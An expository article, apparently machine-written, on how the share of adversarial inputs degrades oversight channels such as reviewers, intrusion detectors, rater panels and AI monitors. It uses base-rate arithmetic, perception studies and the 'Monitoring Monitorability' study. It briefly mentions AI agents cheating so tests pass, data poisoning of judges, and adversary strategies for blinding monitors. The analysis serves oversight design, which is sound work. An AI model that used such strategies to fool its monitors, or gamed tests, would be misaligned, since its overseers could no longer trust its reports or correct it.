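# When the share of adversarial inputs makes an oversight channel uninformative

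## What does it mean for an oversight channel to be uninformative?

An oversight channel is a process that turns inputs into judgements that an overseer acts on. Examples include spam filters, panels of human raters, queues of bug reports, programs that flag suspicious outputs from an AI system, and reward models, which are trained on people's ratings to score another model's answers. Some of the inputs may come from an adversary, someone who wants the judgement to be wrong. The fraction of inputs the adversary controls is the adversarial share, ε, and the remainder, 1 − ε, is the honest share. One would expect a small adversarial share to do little harm and a large one to make the judgements worthless, with a threshold in between. Researchers in statistics, signal processing, economics and machine learning have derived thresholds of roughly this kind, but the thresholds differ widely, largely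 because they were derived for different questions.

Suppose a journal reviewer reads 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are fraudulent. The reviewer flags 80 of the fraudulent papers and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 genuine ones. The flags clearly help an editor decide what to publish. But the fraudsters might learn to write more convincing papers, bribe the reviewer, or slip forged examples into the reviewer's training material. At some point the flags would be no more useful to the editor than a coin toss. Identifying that point requires a way to measure how informative the flags are.

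### Measuring a verdict

The reviewer flags a paper that deserves it with probability 0.8 (the true positive rate, TPR) and a paper that does not with probability 0.1 (the false positive rate, FPR). Youden's J is TPR minus FPR, here 0.7. A perfect reviewer has J = 1, and a reviewer who flags good and bad papers equally often has J = 0.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for J. The reviewer above gets 890 papers right, but a colleague who passes every paper unread gets 900 right. Raykar and Yu (2012) point out in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* that accuracy depends on how common the positive cases are, while J depends only on how well the judge can tell positive cases from negative ones.

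The probability that a flagged paper is fraudulent does depend on how common fraud is. In its odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) by a likelihood ratio to give the odds after it (the posterior odds). The likelihood ratio of a flag is TPR/FPR = 8. The prior odds of fraud are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. For an unflagged paper, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and the probability of fraud falls from 10% to 2.4%.

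Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about the truth, averaged over both outcomes and measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The editor starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each paper and ends with 0.31 on average, so the verdict carries 0.16 bits. The measure goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which also explains why counting correct symbols does not measure the information received. If a source sends 1,000 random binary digits a second and 1% arrive wrong, the receiver gets 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know where the errors are. If half arrive wrong, counting correct digits would give a rate of 500 bits a second, although one could do equally well by "flipping a coin at the receiving point".

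The last measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a yes-or-no verdict, it is the absolute value of J. It becomes useful when the output can take more than two values. Suppose fraudulent papers receive low, middling and high marks with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and genuine papers with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The distance is 0.4, and the editor achieves J = 0.4 by treating a low mark as a flag. No other way of using the marks does better, because total variation distance equals the advantage of the best possible test for telling two distributions apart. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) use this characterisation in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* to compare kinds of adversary.

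Here are four reviewers facing the same pile of papers, a tenth of it fraudulent:

| Reviewer | TPR | FPR | J | Chance of fraud if flagged | Chance of fraud if not flagged | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 47% | 2.4% | 0.16 |
| Weak | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 12% | 8% | 0.003 |
| Coin-tossing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Inverted | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.7 | 2.4% | 47% | 0.16 |

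All the measures reach their no-information values together, but they approach them at different rates. The weak reviewer has a seventh of the careful reviewer's J but only about a sixtieth of the information. Weak reviewers are still useful because their judgments can be combined. A majority vote of 101 independent weak reviewers has a J of about 0.69, nearly as high as the careful reviewer's, whereas the same vote among coin-tossers has a J of zero.

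### No information, no decision value, and misdirection

People call a channel useless for at least three different reasons, and each has its own remedy.

The plainest is that the verdict carries no information. Raykar and Yu define a spammer, in the setting of paid annotators, as someone whose label is statistically independent of the true one. For such an annotator J is zero, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. The definition extends to more than two categories: an annotator who answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, whatever the item, is a spammer too. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, apply the same condition to a whole group. In their model many sensors each send a one-bit report to a fusion centre, which must decide whether a signal is present. They call the centre blind when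 the posterior after all the reports is still the prior, so that no rule for combining reports can beat a guess from background knowledge. (The smallest dishonest share that can bring this about is the blinding fraction, which a later section derives.)

A channel can also carry plenty of information and have no decision value, because nothing it might report would change what the overseer does. Suppose the editor thinks publishing a fraud is exactly as bad as rejecting a genuine paper. The editor should then reject only papers that are more likely than not to be fraudulent. A flag from the careful reviewer raises the probability of fraud only to 47%, so the best policy is still to publish everything. Rejecting the flagged papers would lead to 110 mistakes per thousand papers, compared with 100 from publishing everything. If the editor instead thinks a published fraud is four times as bad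 as a wrongful rejection, the editor should reject any paper with more than a 20% chance of being fraudulent. Acting on the same flags, which still carry 0.16 bits, then reduces the total harm per thousand papers from 400 units to 170, where one wrongful rejection is one unit.

Allenbrand (2026), in *DECIDE-Lab*, proves that a laboratory test has positive value, before subtracting the cost of the test, only if at least one possible result changes the chosen action. Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017), in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, examined a tuberculosis test with 61% sensitivity (its TPR) and 99% specificity (1 minus its FPR) in HIV-positive patients whose sputum smears had come back negative, which gives J = 0.60. They used a treatment threshold from earlier work in Rwanda, which had found that doctors should treat once the probability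 of disease exceeds 12%. If a patient starts at 17%, the average in the Ugandan clinics under study, a negative result lowers the probability to about 7%, and the doctor can withhold treatment. A patient who starts at 40% is still at about 21% after a negative result, so the doctor should treat anyway. Decroo and colleagues put the starting probability above which the test no longer affects treatment at roughly 28%. For oversight, the analogous problem is to find the range of adversarial shares within which a verdict changes a decision.

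The third failure, the dangerous one, occurs when the verdict points the wrong way (J is below zero) and the overseer takes it at face value. If the editor with the four-to-one costs trusts the inverted reviewer in the table, the cost rises to 1,130 units per thousand papers, nearly three times the cost of having no reviewer. Allenbrand's proposition also implies that free information never has negative value, but the proof assumes that the overseer's posteriors are correct, and here they are not. A milder form of the same error can occur without a negative J. If the reviewer starts flagging papers at random and the editor still assigns flags a likelihood ratio of 8, the editor will compute a posterior of 47% for a flagged paper when the correct figure is 10%.

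Automated training procedures are especially vulnerable to this because they often have no step where someone checks whether the verdicts are any good. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied a common method of training language models in which a checker marks a group of answers and the update favours those that score above the group's average. They show that the expected gap between the normalised scores of good and bad answers is J divided by the spread of the rewards, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. They also trained a small model to write Python while deliberately corrupting the checker's marks. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

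### A known liar is a good witness

The last row of the table has the same mutual information as the first. An editor who knows that the reviewer is inverted can reject the unflagged papers and publish the flagged ones, which returns the cost to exactly 170 units. Shannon similarly observes that when a telegraph line always changes the signal in the same reversible way, the receiver can undo the change. Raykar and Yu accordingly rank annotators by the square of J, which gives an annotator who is always wrong the same rank as one who is always right.

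An adversary who expects the overseer to work this out should answer at random instead of lying consistently. In the simulations of *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016), annotators flip the true label with a fixed probability, and the scores are symmetric around a probability of one half. The random annotator is the worst independent adversary, because nobody can learn anything from the labels. So the best attack is J = −1 against a credulous overseer and J = 0 against a well-informed one.

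An editor can learn from a single verdict only with some idea of whether the reviewer is careful or inverted. If the two seem equally likely, the verdict has an average TPR of 0.5 and an average FPR of 0.5, so it is no better than a coin toss. The editor can use known frauds to test which kind of reviewer it is. A careful reviewer flags a known fraud with probability 0.8 and an inverted one with probability 0.2, so each planted fraud that the reviewer flags multiplies the odds that the reviewer is careful by four, and three of them raise the odds from even to 64 to 1. Agreement among reviewers can't replace these tests, because the pattern of agreement would be the same if every reviewer reversed every verdict.

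### Where the adversary enters

The fraudsters, the bribed reviewer and the forged training material are attacks at three different places, and ε counts something different in each.

When the adversary controls some of the items judged, ε is the fraction of submissions it controls. Submitting more frauds of the same kind doesn't change TPR or FPR, so J stays the same. It changes only the prior, and therefore the probability that a flagged or passed item is fraudulent. If the adversary submits frauds that are harder to detect, TPR falls and so does J.

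When the adversary controls some of the judges, ε is the fraction of raters or sensors it controls, as in Kailkhura and colleagues' network. This makes the combined verdict less reliable even if all the items are honest, and how much less depends on the rule for combining judgments. One bribed reviewer in twenty has little effect on a majority vote but complete control over any paper that reviewer decides alone.

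When the adversary controls some of the examples a judge learns from, ε is the fraction of the training set it controls. Blanc and colleagues note that security and machine-learning researchers call one version of this attack data poisoning, in which the adversary inspects the honest examples and then adds examples of its choosing. The added examples affect the judge through the learning procedure, so the harm need not be proportional to ε.

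Even within one entry point, the adversary may be able to add, remove or replace inputs, and Blanc and colleagues treat these as separate models. Adding 100 forged papers to 900 honest ones and replacing 100 of 1,000 honest papers with forgeries both produce a pile that is 10% forged, but replacement also destroys 100 honest papers. If someone only removes inputs, for example by suppressing a tenth of the genuine complaints, the remaining queue contains no false complaints, so counting bad inputs would give an adversarial share of zero.

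### Junk, lies, and lies fitted to the defence

Random junk from careless annotators or bots pulls J towards zero, but it is not always as random as the junk that filters are designed for. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compares methods for removing bad annotators from data on subjective questions. It simulated two kinds of spammer, both with a J of zero. When the spammers answered at random, three standard methods all did noticeably better than the baseline. When they always gave the most common answer, one method, CrowdTruth, failed to filter them out, because they agreed with other annotators fairly often. CrowdTruth again did no better than the baseline against real spammers, which suggests that they answer less randomly than the spammers CrowdTruth is designed for.

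To lie about a label, a labeler must know the right answer or at least have a view on it. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) describes malicious labelers who identify the correct label and then change it. It puts people who misread the instructions in the same class because their labels look identical. Liars can also coordinate, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes colluding annotators as particularly damaging because many methods for combining labels assume that annotators err independently. The 101 weak reviewers above were useful only under that same assumption.

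Falsehood adapted to the defence is harder to define, because "adaptive" has two meanings. One concerns whether the attacker knows the overseer's method. Kailkhura and colleagues distinguish four cases, according to whether the attacker knows the fusion rule and whether the fusion centre knows the attack. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can still try to make each report wrong as often as possible, but reversing every report is not always the best way to do that. If the signal is rare enough, the attacker does best by changing every "absent" to "present" and leaving each "present" unchanged. The sensor then always sends "present", so its J is zero rather than negative.

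In robust statistics, an adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it, while an oblivious adversary must choose the corruption before seeing the sample. Either kind may or may not know the defence. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines an even weaker adversary, whose bad data points must be independent of one another but can still be chosen based on the algorithm.

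An adversary who sees the sample before corrupting it can have much more influence than one who doesn't. Blanc and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that tosses a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary, who can't see the tosses, can barely affect the outcome of a long run, but an adaptive one can count the heads and change a few tosses. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that an overseer can remove most of this advantage by collecting a much larger sample, letting the adversary corrupt it, and running the algorithm on a random part. The sample need only be polynomially larger, though for some tasks some increase is unavoidable. This helps an overseer with millions of data points, but offers little to an editor with three reviewers and no larger panel to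 draw from. It also doesn't protect against an adversary who has studied the defence, since the theorem allows even the oblivious adversary to have studied it.

The share of adversarial inputs doesn't by itself determine whether an oversight channel is informative. In the original pile of papers, a tenth are fraudulent and J is 0.7. If the fraudsters learn what the reviewer looks for and polish their papers until the reviewer flags them no more often than genuine ones, the TPR falls to 0.1 and J falls to zero, though the share of fraud is still a tenth. J would also fall to zero if the share were a hundredth or a half. If the fraudsters instead doubled their output without improving it, the share would rise and J would stay at 0.7. A threshold in ε exists only once someone has specified where the adversary enters, what the adversary knows and can do, what the overseer knows, and whether failure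 means that the channel carries no information, doesn't affect the decision, or misleads the overseer.

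## How does the share of bad inputs change what a monitor's verdict is worth?

Suppose the adversary controls only a share ε of the items judged. Whatever ε is, the monitor catches 90% of bad items (TPR = 0.9) and wrongly flags 10% of good ones (FPR = 0.1). J = TPR − FPR is then always 0.8, but the value of a verdict still depends on ε, which sets the prior probability that an item is bad.

Out of N items, εN are bad. The monitor flags ε·TPR·N of these, along with (1 − ε)·FPR·N good items, so

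share of alarms that are true = ε·TPR / [ε·TPR + (1 − ε)·FPR]

and, by the same counting among the items the monitor lets through,

share of passes that are false = ε(1 − TPR) / [ε(1 − TPR) + (1 − ε)(1 − FPR)].

| Adversarial share | Alarms that are true | Passes that are false | Mutual information (bits) | Share of the initial uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.0025 | 22% |
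| 1% | 8.3% | 0.11% | 0.025 | 31% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.21 | 45% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 | 53% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50% | 0.21 | 45% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 91.7% | 0.025 | 31% |

When 1% of items are bad, eleven in twelve alarms are false, and when 99% are bad, eleven in twelve passes are false. Mutual information is zero when no items are bad, since there is nothing to learn. It rises at first roughly in proportion to ε, the share of bad items, peaks at 0.53 bits when half the items are bad, and returns to zero when all of them are.

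### The range in which a verdict can change a decision

Suppose the overseer rejects an item when the posterior odds that it is bad exceed some threshold θ. If accepting a bad item is C times as costly as rejecting a good one, then θ = 1/C. A flag multiplies the prior odds, ε/(1 − ε), by TPR/FPR, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). The verdict can change the decision only if a flag takes the odds above θ and a pass leaves them below it. Rearranging these two conditions gives

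θ·FPR/TPR < ε/(1 − ε) < θ·(1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR).

With TPR = 0.9, FPR = 0.1 and θ = 1, the verdict matters only when the prior odds lie between 1/9 and 9, which means that between 10% and 90% of items are bad. Below 10% the overseer does best to accept everything, and above 90% to reject everything. Inside the range, following the monitor leads to mistakes on 10% of items, while ignoring it leads to mistakes on a fraction ε or 1 − ε, whichever is smaller. The saving therefore rises linearly from zero at 10% to 40 mistakes per hundred items at 50%, then falls back to zero at 90%. Mutual information does not reveal these cut-offs, since the verdict still carries 0.21 bits at ε = 10%.

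The careful reviewer in the previous section had a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, which gives a range of 11% to 82%. The editor's share of fraudulent papers was 10%, just below that range.

When missing a bad item does far more harm than rejecting a good one, θ is small and the whole range moves down. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, the same monitor is useful when between 0.11% and 8.3% of items are bad. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the range is 0.011% to 0.89%. If 2% of items are then bad, which is above that range, the overseer should not accept even the items that passed, because about one in 440 of them is bad. The risk that passed items are still too dangerous to accept is easier to overlook than the more familiar worry that most alarms about rare events are false.

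Changing θ multiplies the upper and lower odds by the same factor, so their ratio, TPR(1 − FPR)/[FPR(1 − TPR)], is 81 here whatever the costs. Adaptive adversaries shrink this ratio by lowering J, and at J = 0 the two limits coincide. If TPR drops to 0.5 while FPR stays at 0.1, the ratio falls to 9, and with θ = 1 the range is 17% to 64%.

The formula assumes that the overseer has only two options. In practice there is often a less drastic one, such as rereading the item, which has its own, lower θ. An alarm too weak to justify rejecting an item may still justify rereading it, as long as rereading takes little effort. A later section covers the case where it takes more.

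### Intrusion alarms

The classic application of this arithmetic is to intrusion detection, where software scans a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in and raises an alarm. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with one security officer and 1,000,000 log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events. Two of these events are intrusions, so ε is 0.002%. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its FPR must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. Catching only 70% of intrusions at the same FPR lowers the share of true alarms only slightly, to 58%. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, a detector that catches every intrusion raises about 100 false alarms a day and two true ones.

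Passes are almost always correct, mainly because bad inputs are rare. At Axelsson's site, a detector that never raised an alarm would still be right on 99.998% of its passes.

Axelsson compared this requirement with the test results published at the time. Several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, including all those that looked for unusual behaviour. The best of those that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, though Axelsson doubted that the results would carry over to working networks.

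An alarm can be informative even if only 2% of alarms are true. In the example with 100 false alarms a day, an alarm raises the odds of an intrusion from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 50. The officer should look into every alarm if missing an intrusion is more than 50 times as bad as a wasted investigation, which seems likely. Axelsson worried that the officer would stop looking. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on research on power stations, mills and ships, which seemed to indicate that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If that is right, an officer would probably ignore alarms that are false 98% of the time, even though they are informative.

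*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly because most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes a "waiting-time" policy for responding to signals. Waiting for more evidence could help because a second alarm that is independent of the first multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR again. For the monitor in the table with θ = 1, rejecting items only after two independent alarms lowers the bottom of the useful range from 10% to 1.2%. Two alarms set off by the same harmless quirk would not have this effect.

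The share of alarms that are true is also a poor basis for choosing between detectors. In *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues compare two detectors at an ε of 0.001%. The first has an FPR of 0.2% and misses 1% of intrusions, while the second has an FPR of 0.1% and misses 30%. The second detector's alarms are more often true, 0.7% of the time against 0.49%. Gu and colleagues propose scoring detectors by the mutual information divided by the initial uncertainty, which is the last column of the table above. The first detector scores higher on this measure, at 0.49 against 0.34.

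Like Axelsson's calculation, the score shows that false alarms matter most when intrusions are rare. Again at an ε of 0.001%, a detector with a false positive rate and a miss rate of 10% each scores 0.14. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises the score to 0.31, but cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it only to 0.18.

Gu and colleagues prefer this score to a calculation of costs because nobody can estimate the costs of security failures objectively. But which of their two detectors is better depends on those costs. If a missed intrusion is between about 140 and 345 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector that misses 30% of intrusions is better. Above 345, the detector that misses 1% is better, and below 140, neither is worth acting on. No score that leaves out costs can give the right answer in all three cases. Gu and colleagues also set the score to 1 when there are no intrusions,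 although the mutual information is then zero, and to 0 when TPR is below FPR, although an overseer who knows that a detector is inverted can learn from it.

### Moving the threshold

So far TPR and FPR have been fixed, but many monitors compute a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The best threshold depends on ε, because the monitor should flag an item when the likelihood ratio of its score exceeds θ(1 − ε)/ε. Flagging an item should therefore require stronger evidence as bad items become rarer.

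Suppose that the scores of good and bad items follow bell curves of equal spread, and that a threshold midway between them gives a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. If 1% of items are bad and θ = 1, the monitor's verdicts at this threshold are useless. Moving the threshold to its best position lowers TPR to 0.30 and FPR to 0.001. Out of 10,000 items, of which 100 are bad, the monitor now flags about 30 bad ones and 10 good ones. Acting on these flags reduces the number of mistakes to about 80, from the 100 that would result from accepting every item. The verdicts are now slightly useful, even though J has dropped from 0.8 to 0.3. So a lower TPR on rare items does not by itself show that a monitor, whether human or automated, has got worse.

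### People miss more when there is less to find

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained a target, and 30% when 1% of the displays did.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) replicated the result, then showed that the effect was much smaller when people could correct their answers. Twenty young adults each looked for a tool among photographs of toys, clothes, birds and food, in 1,400 displays. The ten who could not change their answers missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when a fiftieth did. The ten who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 4%, 10% and 10% in the same three conditions. Fleck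 and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly out of habit. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but with ten people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule it out.

False alarms also became rarer. In the group that couldn't correct its answers, people wrongly reported a tool in 0.7% of empty displays when tools were common and in 0.06% when they were rarest. J still fell from 0.89 to 0.69, but each alarm became stronger evidence. With tools in 2% of displays, about 96% of alarms were true, compared with 72% if people had kept the error rates they showed when tools were common. Passes became less reliable. Of the displays people passed, 0.63% contained a tool, compared with 0.2% at the earlier error rates. An overseer who thinks a miss is 200 times as bad as a needless second look could rely on passes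 at 0.2% but not at 0.63%.

Researchers have since looked for the effect in many settings, with mixed results:

- *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards.
- *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) found that security professionals, too, often failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare.
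- *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices. One explanation it offers is that the task was fairly easy.

The effect may be much larger at still lower shares. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole difference.

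Hasty key presses may not explain most of this. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed the misses mainly to attention drifting away from the task. The two explanations call for different remedies, because an undo button helps someone who noticed the target a moment too late but not someone whose attention had drifted.

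Few remedies have worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, worked, and it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserting known targets ("catch trials") and found that it caught no more than having two people screen everything. Planted cases are still useful for measuring a reviewer's TPR if they are rare enough not to change it.

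In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied this question in an adversarial setting. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job involving sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Participants at that rate each saw only about three attacks, so the result depends on pooling data from many people, but it agrees with the laboratory work on visual search. Sawyer and Hancock call the implication a "prevalence paradox", in which a better automatic filter makes its users more likely to miss the attacks that get through.

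The paradox reduces the benefit of a filter but need not cancel it. Suppose that a filter cuts attacks from 200 per thousand emails to 10, and that the reader's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% as a result. The number of successful attacks falls from 20 to 3, a sevenfold improvement instead of twentyfold. For the same reason, an attacker who wants as many successes as possible should still send more attacks. Staying rare suits an attacker who needs only one success, or for whom every failed attempt is expensive. (What filters do to the mix of mail that people receive is a matter for a later section.)

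### Sometimes people flag more instead

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. In the first of seven studies, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while those who saw a constant share did not. The shift persisted when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, the shift reversed.

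The same thing happened with less trivial judgments. In one study, 48 people judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to see more of the neutral ones as threats. In another, 84 people acted as members of a research ethics board and read 240 short proposals. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

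For a monitor with fixed error rates, the fraction of items flagged is FPR + J·ε, so an overseer who knows both rates can calculate ε from that fraction. If the monitor in the table flags 18% of items, then 10% are bad. Concept change would bias this estimate. If ε falls and reviewers start flagging 14% of good items instead of 10%, an overseer who still assumes 10% will overestimate ε by about five percentage points. A successful effort to reduce bad items may then look like a failure, which is close to the social problem that Levari and colleagues had in mind.

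Levari and colleagues did not report error rates, because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue. The shift may therefore matter mostly for borderline items. Its effect on a reviewer looking for something definite, like a gun or a forged signature, is less clear.

Feedback seems to partly explain why rarity makes some people flag less and others flag more. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that people flagged less when lesions were rare if they learned after each answer whether it was right. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and, if anything, people flagged slightly more. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) also describes two opposite biases, and feedback can affect which one appears. But feedback can't explain everything, since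 Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found that people missed more targets when they were rare. The clarity of the target may also matter, since a hammer is plainly a tool, but it is less clear what counts as "blue" or "unethical".

Security screeners seldom get feedback on each decision because, as *When experience does not promote expertise* points out, no one would need the screener if the right answer were already known. Earlier conditions also affect later decisions. In the skin-lesion study, people who had just completed a run with feedback in which lesions were rare remained reluctant to flag in the next run, whatever its share of lesions. If reviewers in general adjust this slowly, those used to rare bad items will still be reluctant to flag when bad items suddenly become common.

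### Lie detection

Research on lie detection has its own version of the base-rate argument. In a probability model that Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine proposed in 2001, overall accuracy is the average of people's accuracy on true messages and their accuracy on lies, weighted by the share of each. Because people tend to believe what others tell them, they judge true messages more accurately than lies, so their overall accuracy falls linearly as the share of lies rises.

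Someone who believes 80% of true messages and catches 40% of lies is right 76% of the time when a tenth of the messages are lies, 60% when half are, and 44% when nine tenths are. Their ability to tell lies from truths, as measured by J, is 0.2 throughout. Accuracy in an experiment where half the statements are lies may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary conversation, where the share is probably much lower.

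The straight line follows from arithmetic if the two rates stay constant. The experiments on rare targets give reason to doubt that they do, at least when people learn how common the bad cases are. Test conditions can also make people more suspicious. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* (2020), a study of phishing emails, used equal numbers of phishing and genuine messages. It acknowledges that this may be a problem under Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people believe messages unless something makes them suspicious. It adds that telling participants the purpose of the research may have raised their suspicion further. A TPR from such a study is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary inbox.

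### Scoring AI monitors

Developers now use AI models to monitor other AI models. Comparing these monitors raises the same difficulty, because the models they monitor misbehave at different rates. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, a monitor that can't interpret French gets no information from a model that reasons openly in French.

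To measure this, they need cases where they know the truth, and they get them in three ways. They change something in the agent's instructions and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. They set problems that can be solved in only a few ways and check whether the monitor can find evidence of one of them. They also create situations where the outcome shows whether the agent misbehaved. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the agent must have cheated, and they check whether the monitor noticed.

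They reject two familiar scores, accuracy and F1, because both depend on how common the behaviour is. F1 is the harmonic mean of TPR and precision, the share of alarms that are true. For the monitor with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, F1 is 0.90 when half of the cases are bad, 0.64 when a tenth are and 0.15 when a hundredth are. If a developer made a model better behaved, the monitor's F1 would therefore drop even if the monitor had not changed. When 90% of cases are bad, a monitor that flags everything has a slightly higher F1 (0.947) than this one (0.942). Accuracy is also misleading because it can rank a judge who passes everything above a careful one, as in the previous section.

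Guan and colleagues instead multiply TPR by the true negative rate (1 − FPR) and call the result g-mean². Like Youden's J, it does not depend on ε and is zero for a monitor that flags everything. But J is zero for any monitor that flags at random, while g-mean² can then be anything from 0 to 0.25, depending on how often the monitor flags. A score above 0.25 implies a positive J, but a lower score is ambiguous. For example, a monitor that catches a fifth of bad actions and never raises a false alarm scores 0.20, less than the 0.25 it would get by flagging half of all actions at random, even though each of its alarms is conclusive.

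A score that ignores ε is suitable for comparing monitors across models, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to rely on one. Guan and colleagues note that their monitors often have true negative rates close to 1, so g-mean² mostly tracks TPR. Small differences in FPR matter most in that range. Suppose two monitors both catch 80% of bad actions, but one has an FPR of 0.1% and the other an FPR of 1%. Their scores are almost equal, at 0.799 and 0.792. If one action in a thousand is bad, 44% of the alarms from the monitor with the lower FPR are true, compared with 7% from the other. Developers would do better to publish TPR and FPR separately, so that overseers can put in their own ε and θ.

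Measuring the two rates precisely enough is itself difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's FPR is below 1 in 100,000, the level that Axelsson's small site needed, an evaluator must run it on about 300,000 good items without any false alarms. Measuring TPR requires bad items, which may be scarce. Guan and colleagues had to leave some evaluations out of their comparisons because a model misbehaved too rarely to judge the monitor, and they expect that better-behaved models could make it hard to measure the monitorability of misbehaviour directly.

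## What fraction of dishonest raters can silence a panel?

Suppose now that the adversary controls some of the raters. As in the sensor network of the first section, many raters examine the same item, and each sends one bit, a flag or a pass, to a combiner that decides whether the item is bad. Honest raters all have the same TPR and FPR, and they err independently. Each rater is dishonest with probability ε. *Minimum Byzantine Effort for Blinding Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same probability to measure the effort an attack requires. The combiner is given ε and the honest error rates, but not which raters are dishonest.

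A report picked at random from the panel comes from an honest rater with probability 1 − ε. The J of such a report, the panel's J for short, is therefore

panel's J = (1 − ε)·J + ε·J<sub>d</sub>,

where J is the honest raters' own value and J<sub>d</sub> is the dishonest raters'. The blinding fraction is the smallest ε at which the adversary can bring this sum to zero, so that the combiner learns nothing.

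J<sub>d</sub> depends on the kind of dishonest rater. Guessers answer at random, so J<sub>d</sub> = 0. Flippers form an honest verdict and report the reverse, so J<sub>d</sub> = −J. Informed liars know the truth and report its opposite, so J<sub>d</sub> = −1.

| Dishonest raters | Panel's J | With J = 0.6 and ε = 0.25 | Zero when J = 0.6 | Zero when J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessers | J(1 − ε) | 0.45 | ε = 1 | ε = 1 |
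| Flippers | J(1 − 2ε) | 0.30 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.5 |
| Informed liars | (1 − ε)J − ε | 0.20 | ε = 0.375 | ε = 0.09 |

Raters who guess at random make a panel uninformative only if they make up the whole panel. Flippers, who report the opposite of what they believe, need to make up half of it. That share doesn't depend on how accurate the honest raters are, because flippers misjudge as often as honest raters do, and a flipper who misjudges reports the correct answer. Informed liars know the correct answer and always report the wrong one, so fewer of them are needed when the honest raters are less accurate.

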